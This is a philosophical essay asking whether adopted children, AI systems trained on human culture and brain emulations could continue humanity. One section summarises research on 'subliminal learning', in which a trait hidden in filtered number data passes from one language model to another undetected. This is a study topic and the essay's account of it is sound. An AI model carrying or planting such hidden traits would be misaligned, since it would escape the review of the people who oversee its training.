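Adoptive parents supply none of their child's DNA or cells, yet hardly anyone denies that the child is theirs. This suggests that a family can continue without biological descent. Adoption may show less about whether humanity can, because every adopted child has human ancestors.

### Five ways to become a parent

Suppose a couple called the Khans want a child. They choose an egg donor and a sperm donor, and another woman carries the baby. The Khans die in an accident a week before the birth, and the Lees adopt the newborn. Who are the child's parents?

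The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) sets out the main theories of what gives someone a parent's rights and duties. On a genetic account, the parents are the two donors. On a gestational account, the parent is the woman who carried the baby, because of the effort and risk she took on and the bond that already exists at birth. On an intentional account, the Khans were the parents, since they planned the child and brought everyone together. On a causal account, anyone who caused the child to exist has a claim, including the donors, the Khans, the pregnant woman and perhaps the embryologist. If raising a child makes someone a parent, the Lees will become the parents after they have spent some time raising the child.

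All these accounts face objections. In one example, Bruce stores sperm before a risky medical treatment, the sperm bank mixes up its samples, and a stranger, Bessie, has a child using his. A genetic account implies that this gives Bruce a claim to the child, which many people doubt. Gestational accounts make it hard to explain how men become fathers. Intentional accounts seem to free a man of parental responsibility if he never meant to conceive. Causal accounts make too many people parents, because would-be grandparents who urged a couple to have a baby also helped to cause its existence. On accounts based on rearing, it is unclear who a newborn's parents are, because nobody has reared the child yet.

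A pluralist holds that more than one of these relations can be enough to make someone a parent. This seems the most plausible view, because "parent" covers several roles that the same two people usually fill. A doctor asking about inherited disease needs to hear from the donors, while a school with a feverish child needs to call the Lees. Adoption shows that people can be parents in the moral sense without any biological tie, though it doesn't make the Lees the child's genetic ancestors.

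### Velleman's mirror

Even if genes don't make someone a parent, children may lose something by not knowing the people their genes came from. The philosopher David Velleman argues this in *Family History* (2005) and concludes that it is wrong to conceive a child with anonymously donated eggs or sperm.

Velleman says people can't put into words much of what they know about themselves. This knowledge is of their manner, temperament and style of thinking, and they recognise these much as they recognise a face. They can't easily observe them in themselves, since people tend to pose when they look in a mirror. But they can see from the outside, in their parents, brothers and cousins, what someone like them is like and what such a person can make of a life. Family history also gives traits a meaning. Velleman sees his own discontent in his great-grandparents Nathan and Golda, who left Ukraine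 for London and then London for New York. He cites a review's estimate that about half of adopted people search for their birth parents at some point.

Velleman doesn't oppose adoption, because an adopted child has already lost its biological family and needs another. People who use an anonymous donor, by contrast, plan that loss before the child exists. He thinks they can't defend this by saying that the child would otherwise never have lived, because never existing would not have been bad for anyone.

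The philosopher Sally Haslanger, who has two adopted children, disagrees about how much these children miss. In *Family, Ancestry and Self*, Haslanger (2009) points out that people also learn about themselves from friends and from characters in novels, and that they need some self-knowledge already to notice that a relative resembles them. The resemblances they notice depend partly on what they expect. A friend once told Haslanger that she and her son Isaac looked alike. Nobody had said so before, and the friend thought the reason was that Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white.

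Haslanger also points out that Velleman admits it is imaginative speculation to trace his discontent to Nathan and Golda. If speculation is enough for him, an adopted child can do the same with a few facts from a file. Kornblith (2019), in *Our Sense of Self*, agrees with Velleman that family history shapes how people see themselves, but a story can do that without being true.

The research Haslanger cites found that adopted adults were doing about as well as their peers. Those who had searched for birth relatives had lower self-esteem and more depression, though it was unclear whether these led to the search or resulted from it. She thinks contact with biological relatives is valuable today largely because our culture treats the biological family as the normal one. She compares it to Adam Smith's linen shirt, which a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe needed to appear in public, though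 the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Haslanger would rather change the cultural expectation than make every family meet it.

She is surely right that people can live well without knowing their biological relatives. But the comparison with the shirt may go too far, since a birth mother can tell her son about a heart condition, or how a temper like his changes with age, whatever the culture expects. Velleman told Haslanger that he was concerned with what we owe people we are thinking of creating, which may be more than what everyone needs for a good life. Many countries are moving towards a ban on anonymous donation, according to *What Do We Owe Our Genetic Relatives?* (2025). One can support such a ban without thinking donor conception itself is wrong.

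If Velleman is right, relatives are valuable because of what a person can learn from them. That gives our successors a reason to want to know where they came from, but it doesn't show that successors without human ancestors would fail to continue humanity.

### Wanting a child of one's own

In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* (2014), the philosopher Tina Rulli assumes for the sake of argument that people who want a child have a duty to adopt one who needs a home, and asks whether wanting a genetic child could outweigh that duty. She considers eight reasons for the preference and thinks that only the wish to experience pregnancy might be enough.

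Some people want to carry on the family. Rulli answers that an adopted child can keep up the family's language, customs and beliefs, if people owe that to their ancestors. If the aim is to pass on genes, each descendant's expected share of them halves with every generation. Other people want a child with their own temperament or talents, but a musical couple can have a child with no ear for music, and a good parent has to be ready for that.

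Rulli gives more credit to the idea that the genetic tie matters for its own sake. Suppose a hospital accidentally swaps two newborns, and each couple takes home the other's baby. Most people think that both couples have the wrong child and that they may prefer their genetic child. Yet parents with one genetic child and one adopted child must not favour the genetic one. Rulli concludes that the tie has at most modest value, since it makes no difference to how parents should treat the children they have.

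A consideration can matter a great deal when people decide whom to accept and stop mattering once they have accepted them. A country may ask where applicants were born when it decides whom to admit, and still owe all its citizens the same protection. Something similar could be true of successors. People might reasonably prefer to create human descendants rather than other minds, but if those minds already lived among them, ancestry would be a poor reason for treating them worse.

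### Families without the genetic tie

If parental care depended on shared genes, adopted children should get less of it. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) tested this in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, using an American survey that followed children from kindergarten into first grade. Families with two adoptive parents invested more in their children than any other type of family, partly because they were better off. After the researchers adjusted for this, adoptive couples invested about as much as couples raising their biological children, and more in most respects than other kinds of family.

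Agencies screen people who want to adopt, and nearly everyone who adopts does so deliberately. The study therefore compares a selected group of parents with other parents. It shows that parents can be just as devoted without a genetic tie, but it doesn't show that the tie has no effect on parents in general.

The findings on stepfamilies are more troubling. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that stepfathers killed young children at more than a hundred times the rate of genetic fathers. Other researchers dispute the size of the difference, and these killings are so rare that we can infer little about the typical stepfather even from a large ratio.

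Hamilton and colleagues did not find that adoptive parents care less for their children, even though they, like stepparents, have no genetic tie to the child. The lack of a genetic tie therefore can't be the whole explanation for why stepparents care less. One likely reason for the difference is that adoptive parents were looking for a child, while stepparents were looking for a partner and the child was already there.

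Susan Golombok's group in Britain has followed children born through donation and surrogacy since infancy. In the latest round, reported in *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the group visited them at age 20 and compared 22 surrogacy families, 17 egg donation families and 26 sperm donation families with 52 families who had conceived without help. According to HealthDay's summary, *Third-Party Assisted Reproduction Does Not Influence Psychological Adjustment* (2023), assisted reproduction did not interfere with good relationships with mothers or with the young people's psychological adjustment.

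A study of this size could easily miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Many of the young people also didn't know how they were conceived. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that by the time the children were 20, all the surrogacy parents and 88 per cent of the egg donation parents had told them, but only 42 per cent of the sperm donation parents had. Most children born in these ways also have a biological tie to at least one of the parents who raise them, so adoption is a cleaner test. Rulli cites a review of 39 studies in which children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached as children who were not adopted.

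### Do makers become parents?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that people who built a conscious machine would have duties to it much like those of parents. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine, and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son to afford a boat. The boy owes his existence to his parents, but that doesn't give them the right to end it.

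On their view, makers owe a conscious machine more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and much of its character. The comparison with parents fits best if the machine needs support at first and its maker shapes it as it grows, and less well if it has mature judgment from the start. Someone who took over a machine from an earlier caretaker could acquire similar duties, as an adoptive parent does. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that before creating a machine, makers would have to ask whether existing would be good for it at all.

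A writer for MIT Technology Review objected in *Our Robotic Children* (2015) that parents' devotion is hormonal and owes little to philosophical principles. Hormones may explain the devotion, but a father who feels nothing for his daughter is still obliged to feed her.

These arguments concern what makers owe, and we can owe something to a being that does not continue our line. The philosopher David Archard points out that an abusive father may have to go on supporting his child after losing all his parental rights. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that the creators of artificial life might have duties like those of a parent to a child or of an owner to a pet. People owe their dogs a great deal even though a dog does not continue their family.

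### From adopted children to successors

The argument from adoption to successors needs four steps:

1. An adopted child is as much its parents' child as a biological child would be.
2. So a family can continue through someone who doesn't descend from it.
3. Humanity is related to its successors as a family is related to its children.
4. So humanity can continue through successors who don't descend from humans.

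Few people would now dispute the first step, but customs differ over the second. The Roman emperor Nerva adopted Trajan, who wasn't related to him but succeeded him as his son. British law treats an adopted child as its parents' own for almost every purpose, but doesn't let the child inherit a peerage. Rulli's point about language and customs supports the Roman practice, at least if there is more to being a family than passing on a title.

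The third step is the weak one. Adoption moves a child from one human family to another, and the child descends from humans either way. Over the long run it hardly affects the human family tree, because the descendants of adopted and biological children will eventually be the same people. No society has adopted children who came from outside humanity, so we can't learn from adoption whether humanity would continue through them. One can consistently hold that upbringing decides which family a child belongs to and that birth decides whether the child belongs to humanity.

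People who want human descendants to inherit the Earth often appeal to what parents feel for their biological children, but adoptive parents feel it too. If family love is the model for what we should feel about the future, that model doesn't require descent, and anyone who does require it needs a different argument.

### The last generation

Imagine that nobody has been able to conceive for decades. The last few thousand people are in their fifties. They have artificial wombs and enough healthy years left to raise one generation of children, and they have three options.

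| Whom they raise | Human ancestors? | Human biology? | Human upbringing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Infants from frozen embryos, unrelated to anyone alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Infants whom chemists build from raw materials | No | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Non-human minds that start out ignorant and dependent | No | No | Yes |

If the embryos in (a) grew into healthy children, almost everyone would say that humanity had been saved, even though none of the children descended from the people who raised them. So humanity can continue without descendants of the people alive at the time. This is consistent with the descent criterion, since the embryos came from human beings who died earlier.

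In (b), suppose that the chemists used a program that hit on workable genomes by chance, so they copied no person's genome. Real chemists would almost certainly work from human DNA, which would raise again the question of whether copying is a kind of descent. The children learn to talk, quarrel over food and look after the old people who grow frail. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine such infants growing up unnoticed in our society, and think it would be a cruel mistake to care less about them after discovering their origin. Some who give descent moral weight needn't disagree. Two writers whom Piotrowska (2012) criticises in *Who Are My Parents?* hold that a genealogical relation to *Homo sapiens* is sufficient for full moral consideration, which leaves open that other things are sufficient too.

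Most of us would probably say that humanity continues in (b), though with less confidence than in (a). Some would feel that a chain of births going back to the first cells had been broken, and the case doesn't show that they are wrong to mind. Velleman's argument gives another reason to choose the embryos if both are available, because the children in (b) would have no biological relatives to learn about themselves from.

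Upbringing matters a great deal in (b), where it seems to supply the connection to the human past that ancestry doesn't. Children whom a machine grew from frozen embryos, long after everyone had died, would still be connected to that past by ancestry. If the same machine raised children built from raw materials and taught them nothing about us, they would seem more like a second species that happened to resemble us.

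Anyone who thinks descent is necessary has to say that in (b) humanity dies with the old people. But suppose the nursery raises equal numbers of both kinds of infant and loses the records. On this view, only half the children would continue humanity, and neither they nor the people who love them could tell which half. The difference would also disappear quickly. If the children grew up and paired off at random, a person born four generations later would have 16 ancestors from the nursery, with a 1 in 65,536 chance that all 16 had been built from raw materials.

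Many people who accept (b) will hesitate at (c). Neither the children in (b) nor minds such as AI systems are our descendants, so the hesitation must have a source other than descent, such as the lack of a human body or doubt about whether those minds feel anything. These people could hold that either human ancestry or human biology is enough, but then ancestry isn't necessary. Only people who hesitated at (b) treat descent as essential.

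In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began a small trial of something like (c). They took in a baby chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and to respond to dozens of spoken phrases, but she never spoke, and Donald began to imitate her food bark. A planet of affectionately raised chimpanzees would not continue humanity, because upbringing passes on only what the child can take up. Adoption works as well as it does because human infants are so good at learning from whoever raises them. How close the minds in (c) came to continuing humanity would depend on how much they could take up and on whether they had any experiences at all.

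The minds in (c) displace no one, because the people who raise them are the last anyway. Adoptive parents expect their child to outlive them, but they don't agree to die early to make room. Someone could gladly raise the minds in (c) and still oppose any plan to replace people who could have children of their own. Adoption also meets an existing need, whereas a mind that nobody has built doesn't need a family. In her work on the value of adoption, Rulli stresses that adoptive parents give a child the family it needs.

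## Can AI trained on human culture count as our descendants?

Cultural descent is the inheritance of behaviour, knowledge or values through learning instead of genes. A child raised by the last people on Earth would get her language, jokes and sense of fairness from them, whether or not she had any of their DNA. An AI system trained on human writing also learns a good deal from people. If cultural descent counts as descent, some AI systems may have human ancestors.

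### Two channels of inheritance

Dual inheritance theory treats genes and culture as two channels that carry information between generations and affect each other. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman worked out much of the mathematics in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson extended the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Dairying is the usual example of the two channels interacting. Most adult mammals digest milk sugar poorly. Where people learned dairying from one another, adults with a gene variant that let them digest milk sugar had more surviving children, so dairying made the variant more common.

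Culture can also spread in ways that genes can't, and biased copying is one of the simplest. Suppose a share p of the adults in a population boil their drinking water, and each young person watches two adults chosen at random. If both boil it, she will too, and if neither does, she won't. The two differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and she then copies the one who boils with probability (1 + B)/2, where B measures how much better the habit looks to a learner. The share in the next generation is

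p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 + B)/2 = p + Bp(1 − p),

so the frequency changes by Bp(1 − p). If a tenth of the adults boil their water and B is 0.2, the change is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the share rises from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent. The habit spreads fastest when half the population has it, because learners then see a disagreement most often. It reaches 90 per cent after 22 generations.

The formula has no term for the number of children people have. A habit can spread even if people with the habit have fewer children than others, as long as enough of the young learn it from someone other than their parents.

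An ancestor's expected share of a descendant's DNA halves with each generation, and after ten it is about a tenth of one per cent. Culture doesn't have to dilute this way. Some ninety generations separate us from Euclid, but a student who follows his proof that there are infinitely many primes learns all of it. The proof could also vanish in one generation if nobody learned it. A person has two genetic parents but may have hundreds of cultural ones, some of them younger than she is. Cultural descent can also go both ways, as when a grandmother teaches a boy to read and he teaches her to use her phone.

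### Mind children

In 1987, long before machines could hold a conversation, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted machines that we could be proud of "when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected people to live off the machines' labour for a while and then fade away, like old parents whose children have left home. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

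But when a generation of adults dies, people remain, because the children are people. Moravec assumes in his comparison that robots would continue humanity in the same way, which is the point in dispute. He was more guarded in his 1991 paper *The Universal Robot*, where he wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

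Moravec also expected people to move their own minds into machines, an idea that has admirers too. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host telling his dinner guests that theirs is the last generation that will need to think about having children biologically, since they can upload themselves instead. An upload would copy one person, whereas today's language models learned from the writing of a great many people and don't copy any one of them.

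They are also unlike the children Moravec had in mind. 虎嗅网's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, reports that he had expected people to decide every detail of the machines' motives and write them into the code. Neural networks develop their abilities from data instead, and he now thinks we will have to make way for them whatever we do. Parents don't write their children's motives either, so the comparison with children survives this loss of control. But we lose one reason to expect the machines to share our values, which was that we would have programmed those values in.

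### Pebbles, novels and viruses

The economist Robin Hanson says future AIs are "literally our descendants". In his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he defines "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. By this definition, he thinks, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass the tendencies on to the AIs they help build.

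*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* sets out the definition more fully. In its general form, Darwinian selection favours anything that tends to cause similar things with a similar tendency. The things it causes are its descendants, and DNA is only one way of producing them.

Hanson accepts some odd consequences. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, though they share almost nothing with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche is a longer line of descent, but it also ends. A computer virus that copies itself may last longer still, especially if it can vary its copies. A novel has something in common with its author, and if other writers imitate it, both they and their novels are the first author's descendants. He admits that novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on novels.

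These cases make his usage consistent, but they also make "descendant" a very broad term. If pebbles qualify, being a descendant can't be what makes a successor continue humanity. Hanson needs further criteria, and he offers some. He says the descendants that most deserve our indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs do well on these tests. But his opponents worry that AIs would harm our other descendants, and his definition doesn't address that worry.

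Hanson says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them but indulge their descendants, and that future AIs are descendants. But he also counts people whose behaviour we influence as cultural descendants, which blurs the distinction between rivals and descendants that his argument depends on. By that definition, a company that copies a competitor's methods is both the competitor's descendant and its rival. An AI that learned from human writing and took over human jobs could also be both.

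Commenters on the post objected that he was using a biological term too loosely. He is, but loose use can be harmless. Scholars draw family trees of medieval manuscripts, using shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which. A better comment was that calling something else a descendant doesn't give us the same reasons to care about it. Most people take "descendants" to mean children and grandchildren, so they agree that we have reason to favour them. Once the word also covers pebbles and imitators of novels, they have no reason to keep agreeing.

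Hanson could reply that people care about more than DNA in their grandchildren too. A grandson who looked like his grandparents but rejected everything they believed in might disappoint them. They would probably still treat him as family, though, which suggests that shared culture isn't all they care about either.

### Which lineage?

Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, agrees that machines are likely to inherit from our culture. But in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he objects that Hanson confuses different lineages. A person carries several lines of inheritance, including DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, and each has its own generations. Tyler points out that even the bacteria we excrete would be our descendants under Hanson's definition, though nobody favors them over a child.

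One lineage can also flourish at another's expense. Tyler blames ideas for the fall in birth rates, because people who spend time and money learning and spreading ideas have less of both for raising children. When people got most of their ideas from their families, an idea that left them childless would soon have died out, because few others would have learned it. An idea that passes between strangers can spread without helping anyone's family. This explanation is open to dispute, but the biased-copying model shows that the mechanism is possible. In the extreme case, machines would keep all our ideas going and nobody would have children.

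Tyler is right that genetic and cultural interests can diverge, but it doesn't follow that we should favor our genes. A couple who have one child and write six books aren't necessarily making a mistake. The "interests" of a gene or an idea are only what makes it spread, and people can want other things. Tyler's objection blocks Hanson's inference from cultural inheritance to loyalty, but it doesn't settle which inheritance we should care about.

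### What a language model takes from human text

A language model is a neural network with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights, which start out random. Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error is usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent.

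To predict human text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and how jokes are structured, along with common mistakes and prejudices. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it. In one respect they depend on human culture more than people do, because they start training with random weights and no knowledge, while a child who learns to read already has a body, affections and several years of experience.

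Hanson says that AIs are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they are capable of inheriting. But growing up in a culture doesn't make a learner capable of inheriting all of it. Gua, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family, never spoke. Text also limits what a model can inherit, because written instructions convey only part of how to knead dough or calm a baby, and many languages have hardly any written texts. A model trained on text learns about hunger only from what people write about it.

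Values are a harder case than facts. A model that learns to predict human writing learns to predict both kind people and swindlers, but it need not share the values of either, just as a person can explain Aztec religion without believing in it. Developers later give the model a more settled character by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers they prefer. If AIs value friendship and liberty, as Hanson expects, this will be partly because companies chose those values from the many in the text. Schools also choose what to pass on, but their pupils don't start out able to speak equally well for every side.

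In a 2025 *Science* article, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that we should think of large AI models as a cultural and social technology, like writing or print. Such technologies let people use what others have learned. If that is all a model does, it is no more our descendant than a library is. Libraries can preserve a culture, but if they were all that remained, humanity would not have survived.

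*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI as starting to act as an independent source of innovation, and recommendation software as changing who learns what from whom. The comparison with libraries no longer fits once AI systems add to the culture and other systems learn from the additions, because libraries don't write new books. People learn from the additions too, so on Hanson's definition, a teenager who picks up a turn of phrase from a chatbot is the chatbot's descendant. If AI systems taught most children, people and AI would be cultural descendants of each other.

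### Learning without human teachers

Later stages of training can weaken the link to human culture. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn a method that nobody taught it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It won 100 games to none against an earlier program that had learned from human games. Human players already used some of the opening sequences it found, but it hadn't inherited them, just as the woman on the distant planet hadn't inherited her DNA from her double in Leeds.

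Reinforcement learning usually comes after a language model has trained on human text, so it alters what the model inherited from us instead of replacing it. Dual inheritance theory allows for this in people, who use trial and error to improve what they have learned and then teach the improved version. A pupil who surpasses her teacher has still learned from him. But as more of a system's behaviour comes from its own trials, less of it can come from us.

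Models also learn from text that other models wrote. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents this as a response to the shortage of usable human text and says that developers often have a model rephrase web pages while preserving the information. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes producing over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. One of the report's data mixes totaled 20 trillion tokens. In *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs trains several small models on an entirely synthetic dataset, and they remain competitive with openly available models of similar size.

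Culture can still be passed on through rephrased text. Many medieval Europeans learned from Aristotle through Latin translations of Arabic translations. But something may be lost each time a text is rephrased. Suppose a saying appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that reproduces everything in the right proportions writes 10,000 new documents. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the saying, in which case a model trained only on those documents couldn't learn it from them. Real models increase this risk because they produce typical text disproportionately often. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), repeated training on synthetic text makes the output less and less varied. Successors at the end of such a chain might lose the work of our minor poets while still inheriting the kind of verse found in greeting cards.

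### Owls in the numbers

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student model trained on a filtered set of these sequences came to favour owls too. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same base model, or at least behaving very similarly. The signal seems to lie mostly in a few places where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which hiding those places from the student removed most of the effect.

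In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait for ten generations. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 90 examples each until the copies mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. Each of these teachers produced 30,000 number sequences. The team discarded any containing words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, then repeated the process with that copy as the teacher. Owls came up in 55.6 per cent of answers in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. If the rate had halved with each generation, as an ancestor's expected share of a descendant's DNA does, it would have ended at about 0.1 per cent.

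The trait could also persist without showing in the models' answers. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that normally come before each question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. The researchers also measured the internal difference between the tenth-generation models and the original with the instructions in place. When they added that difference to the original model at full strength, it mentioned owls in 19 per cent of answers, even without the instructions. People can likewise pass on a gene variant that has no visible effect on them.

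Vo and colleagues studied only three chains, and they picked two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but reports none in one of the models tested. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it partly to features specific to each model, which would explain why it transfers less reliably between model families.

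When a trait does pass from a teacher model to its student, others may come with it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students of a teacher with a favourite colour often favour similar colours more too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, a trait that a model picked up from numbers also affected the images it generated.

These student models seem to have picked up a preference for owls because they were already so similar to their teachers. That is more like a family resemblance than like arithmetic, which a person can learn from anybody. If developers keep training models on the output of related models, AI systems could come to share traits that nobody chose and nobody can find by reading the data. They would still descend from human writing, but they might share more and more traits that didn't come from us.

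### A different criterion

Even an AI that inherited all of human culture would fail the descent criterion, because the criterion requires biological descent. Anyone who counts such an AI as continuing humanity is using a different test, under which a successor continues humanity if it inherits enough of our culture. This may be the better test, because it explains why Neanderthals seem to have died out even though they have billions of descendants, and why humanity would seem to continue if chemists built children from raw materials and the last people raised them.

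But cultural descent doesn't seem sufficient. Suppose that after we die out, aliens on a distant planet pick up our old broadcasts, and within a century their children are learning Swahili and playing Bach. Some of our culture would have survived, but few of us would say that humanity had. A defender could answer that these aliens already had a culture, whereas an AI trained on our writing has no other. It then matters how much of a successor's culture comes from us, which raises the same problem as the Neanderthals' 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning and many rounds of training on synthetic text, it would be hard even to say how to measure the human share.

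Cultural descent doesn't seem necessary either. If the machine that thawed the frozen embryos taught the children nothing about us, they would have almost none of our culture, but many people would still think humanity had another chance. Someone could accept either kind of descent as enough, but then biological descent would no longer be necessary.

Descent in a family doesn't depend on which genes a child gets, but people care a great deal about which parts of a culture survive. An AI that had learned only our techniques of fraud and torture would have a long human inheritance, and hardly anyone would be glad to see it carry on. Hanson lists things like love, art and inquiry, and much of the appeal of his view comes from their value. Origin may still matter, since aliens who happened to write *Hamlet* would not be carrying on Shakespeare's tradition. But a tradition can pass to anyone able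 to learn it, so the cultural test gives no reason to insist on human parents.

Training on human culture gives no reason to prefer AI systems to people. Human children inherit the same culture, including the parts that nobody has written down, and the fact that an AI learned from us would not oblige them to make way for it.

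## Would emulated human brains be our descendants?

Unlike a language model, an emulation would copy one particular person. It would have no cells and nobody would have given birth to it, so it should fail a test of biological descent. But it would take far more from that person than any child takes from a parent, which makes it a hard case for anyone who values descent for what it passes on.

### From a brain to a program

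*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent something, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

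To emulate a brain, researchers would first record how its neurons behave while it is alive. After death, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from one slice to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses where they pass signals. Programmers would then turn the map into a working model and connect it to a physical or virtual body, so that its actions affect what it senses.

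A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to guess these or fit them to other data. In a fly model from 2024, every neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total passes a threshold, which is the same for all neurons. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. Nobody knows how much more detail a faithful emulation would need. It might have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons and the way synapses change when a brain learns.

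### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain or shown that they have emulated the whole brain of any other animal. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals and models that reproduce some of the animals' behavior.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has had a connectome, or wiring map, since 1986. A 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 a team published the wiring of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* calls it the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about a cubic millimetre,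 less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Mapping and checking one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome to under $100 billion. The brain images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

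Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Researchers have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons and without copying any person's wiring. A 2026 review concludes that the main limit is how much of a living brain researchers can measure, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026). Even in the worm, Zanichelli and colleagues report, researchers have recorded only about half the neurons at once.

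The boldest claims are about the fly. Early in 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. The brain is the simple 2024 model, and it steers through a handful of the more than one thousand neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. What the virtual fly sees has almost no effect on what it does, and learning is largely missing. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* calls for better evidence than a video, such as the activity pattern by which a real fly keeps track of its heading.

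Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation reproduces a brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Better evidence comes from a model presented at a November neuroscience meeting and reported by 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. Its builders connected the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles, and when the virtual fly turned, the activity in one group of neurons resembled that of living flies making similar movements. The model therefore offers evidence about neural activity as well as movement, but only for walking.

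### Child, clone, copy

If the technology eventually works on people, an emulation would inherit a person's memories and learned skills, which a child doesn't, but it wouldn't carry the person's genes.

| | Genes | Memories | Character | Causal origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
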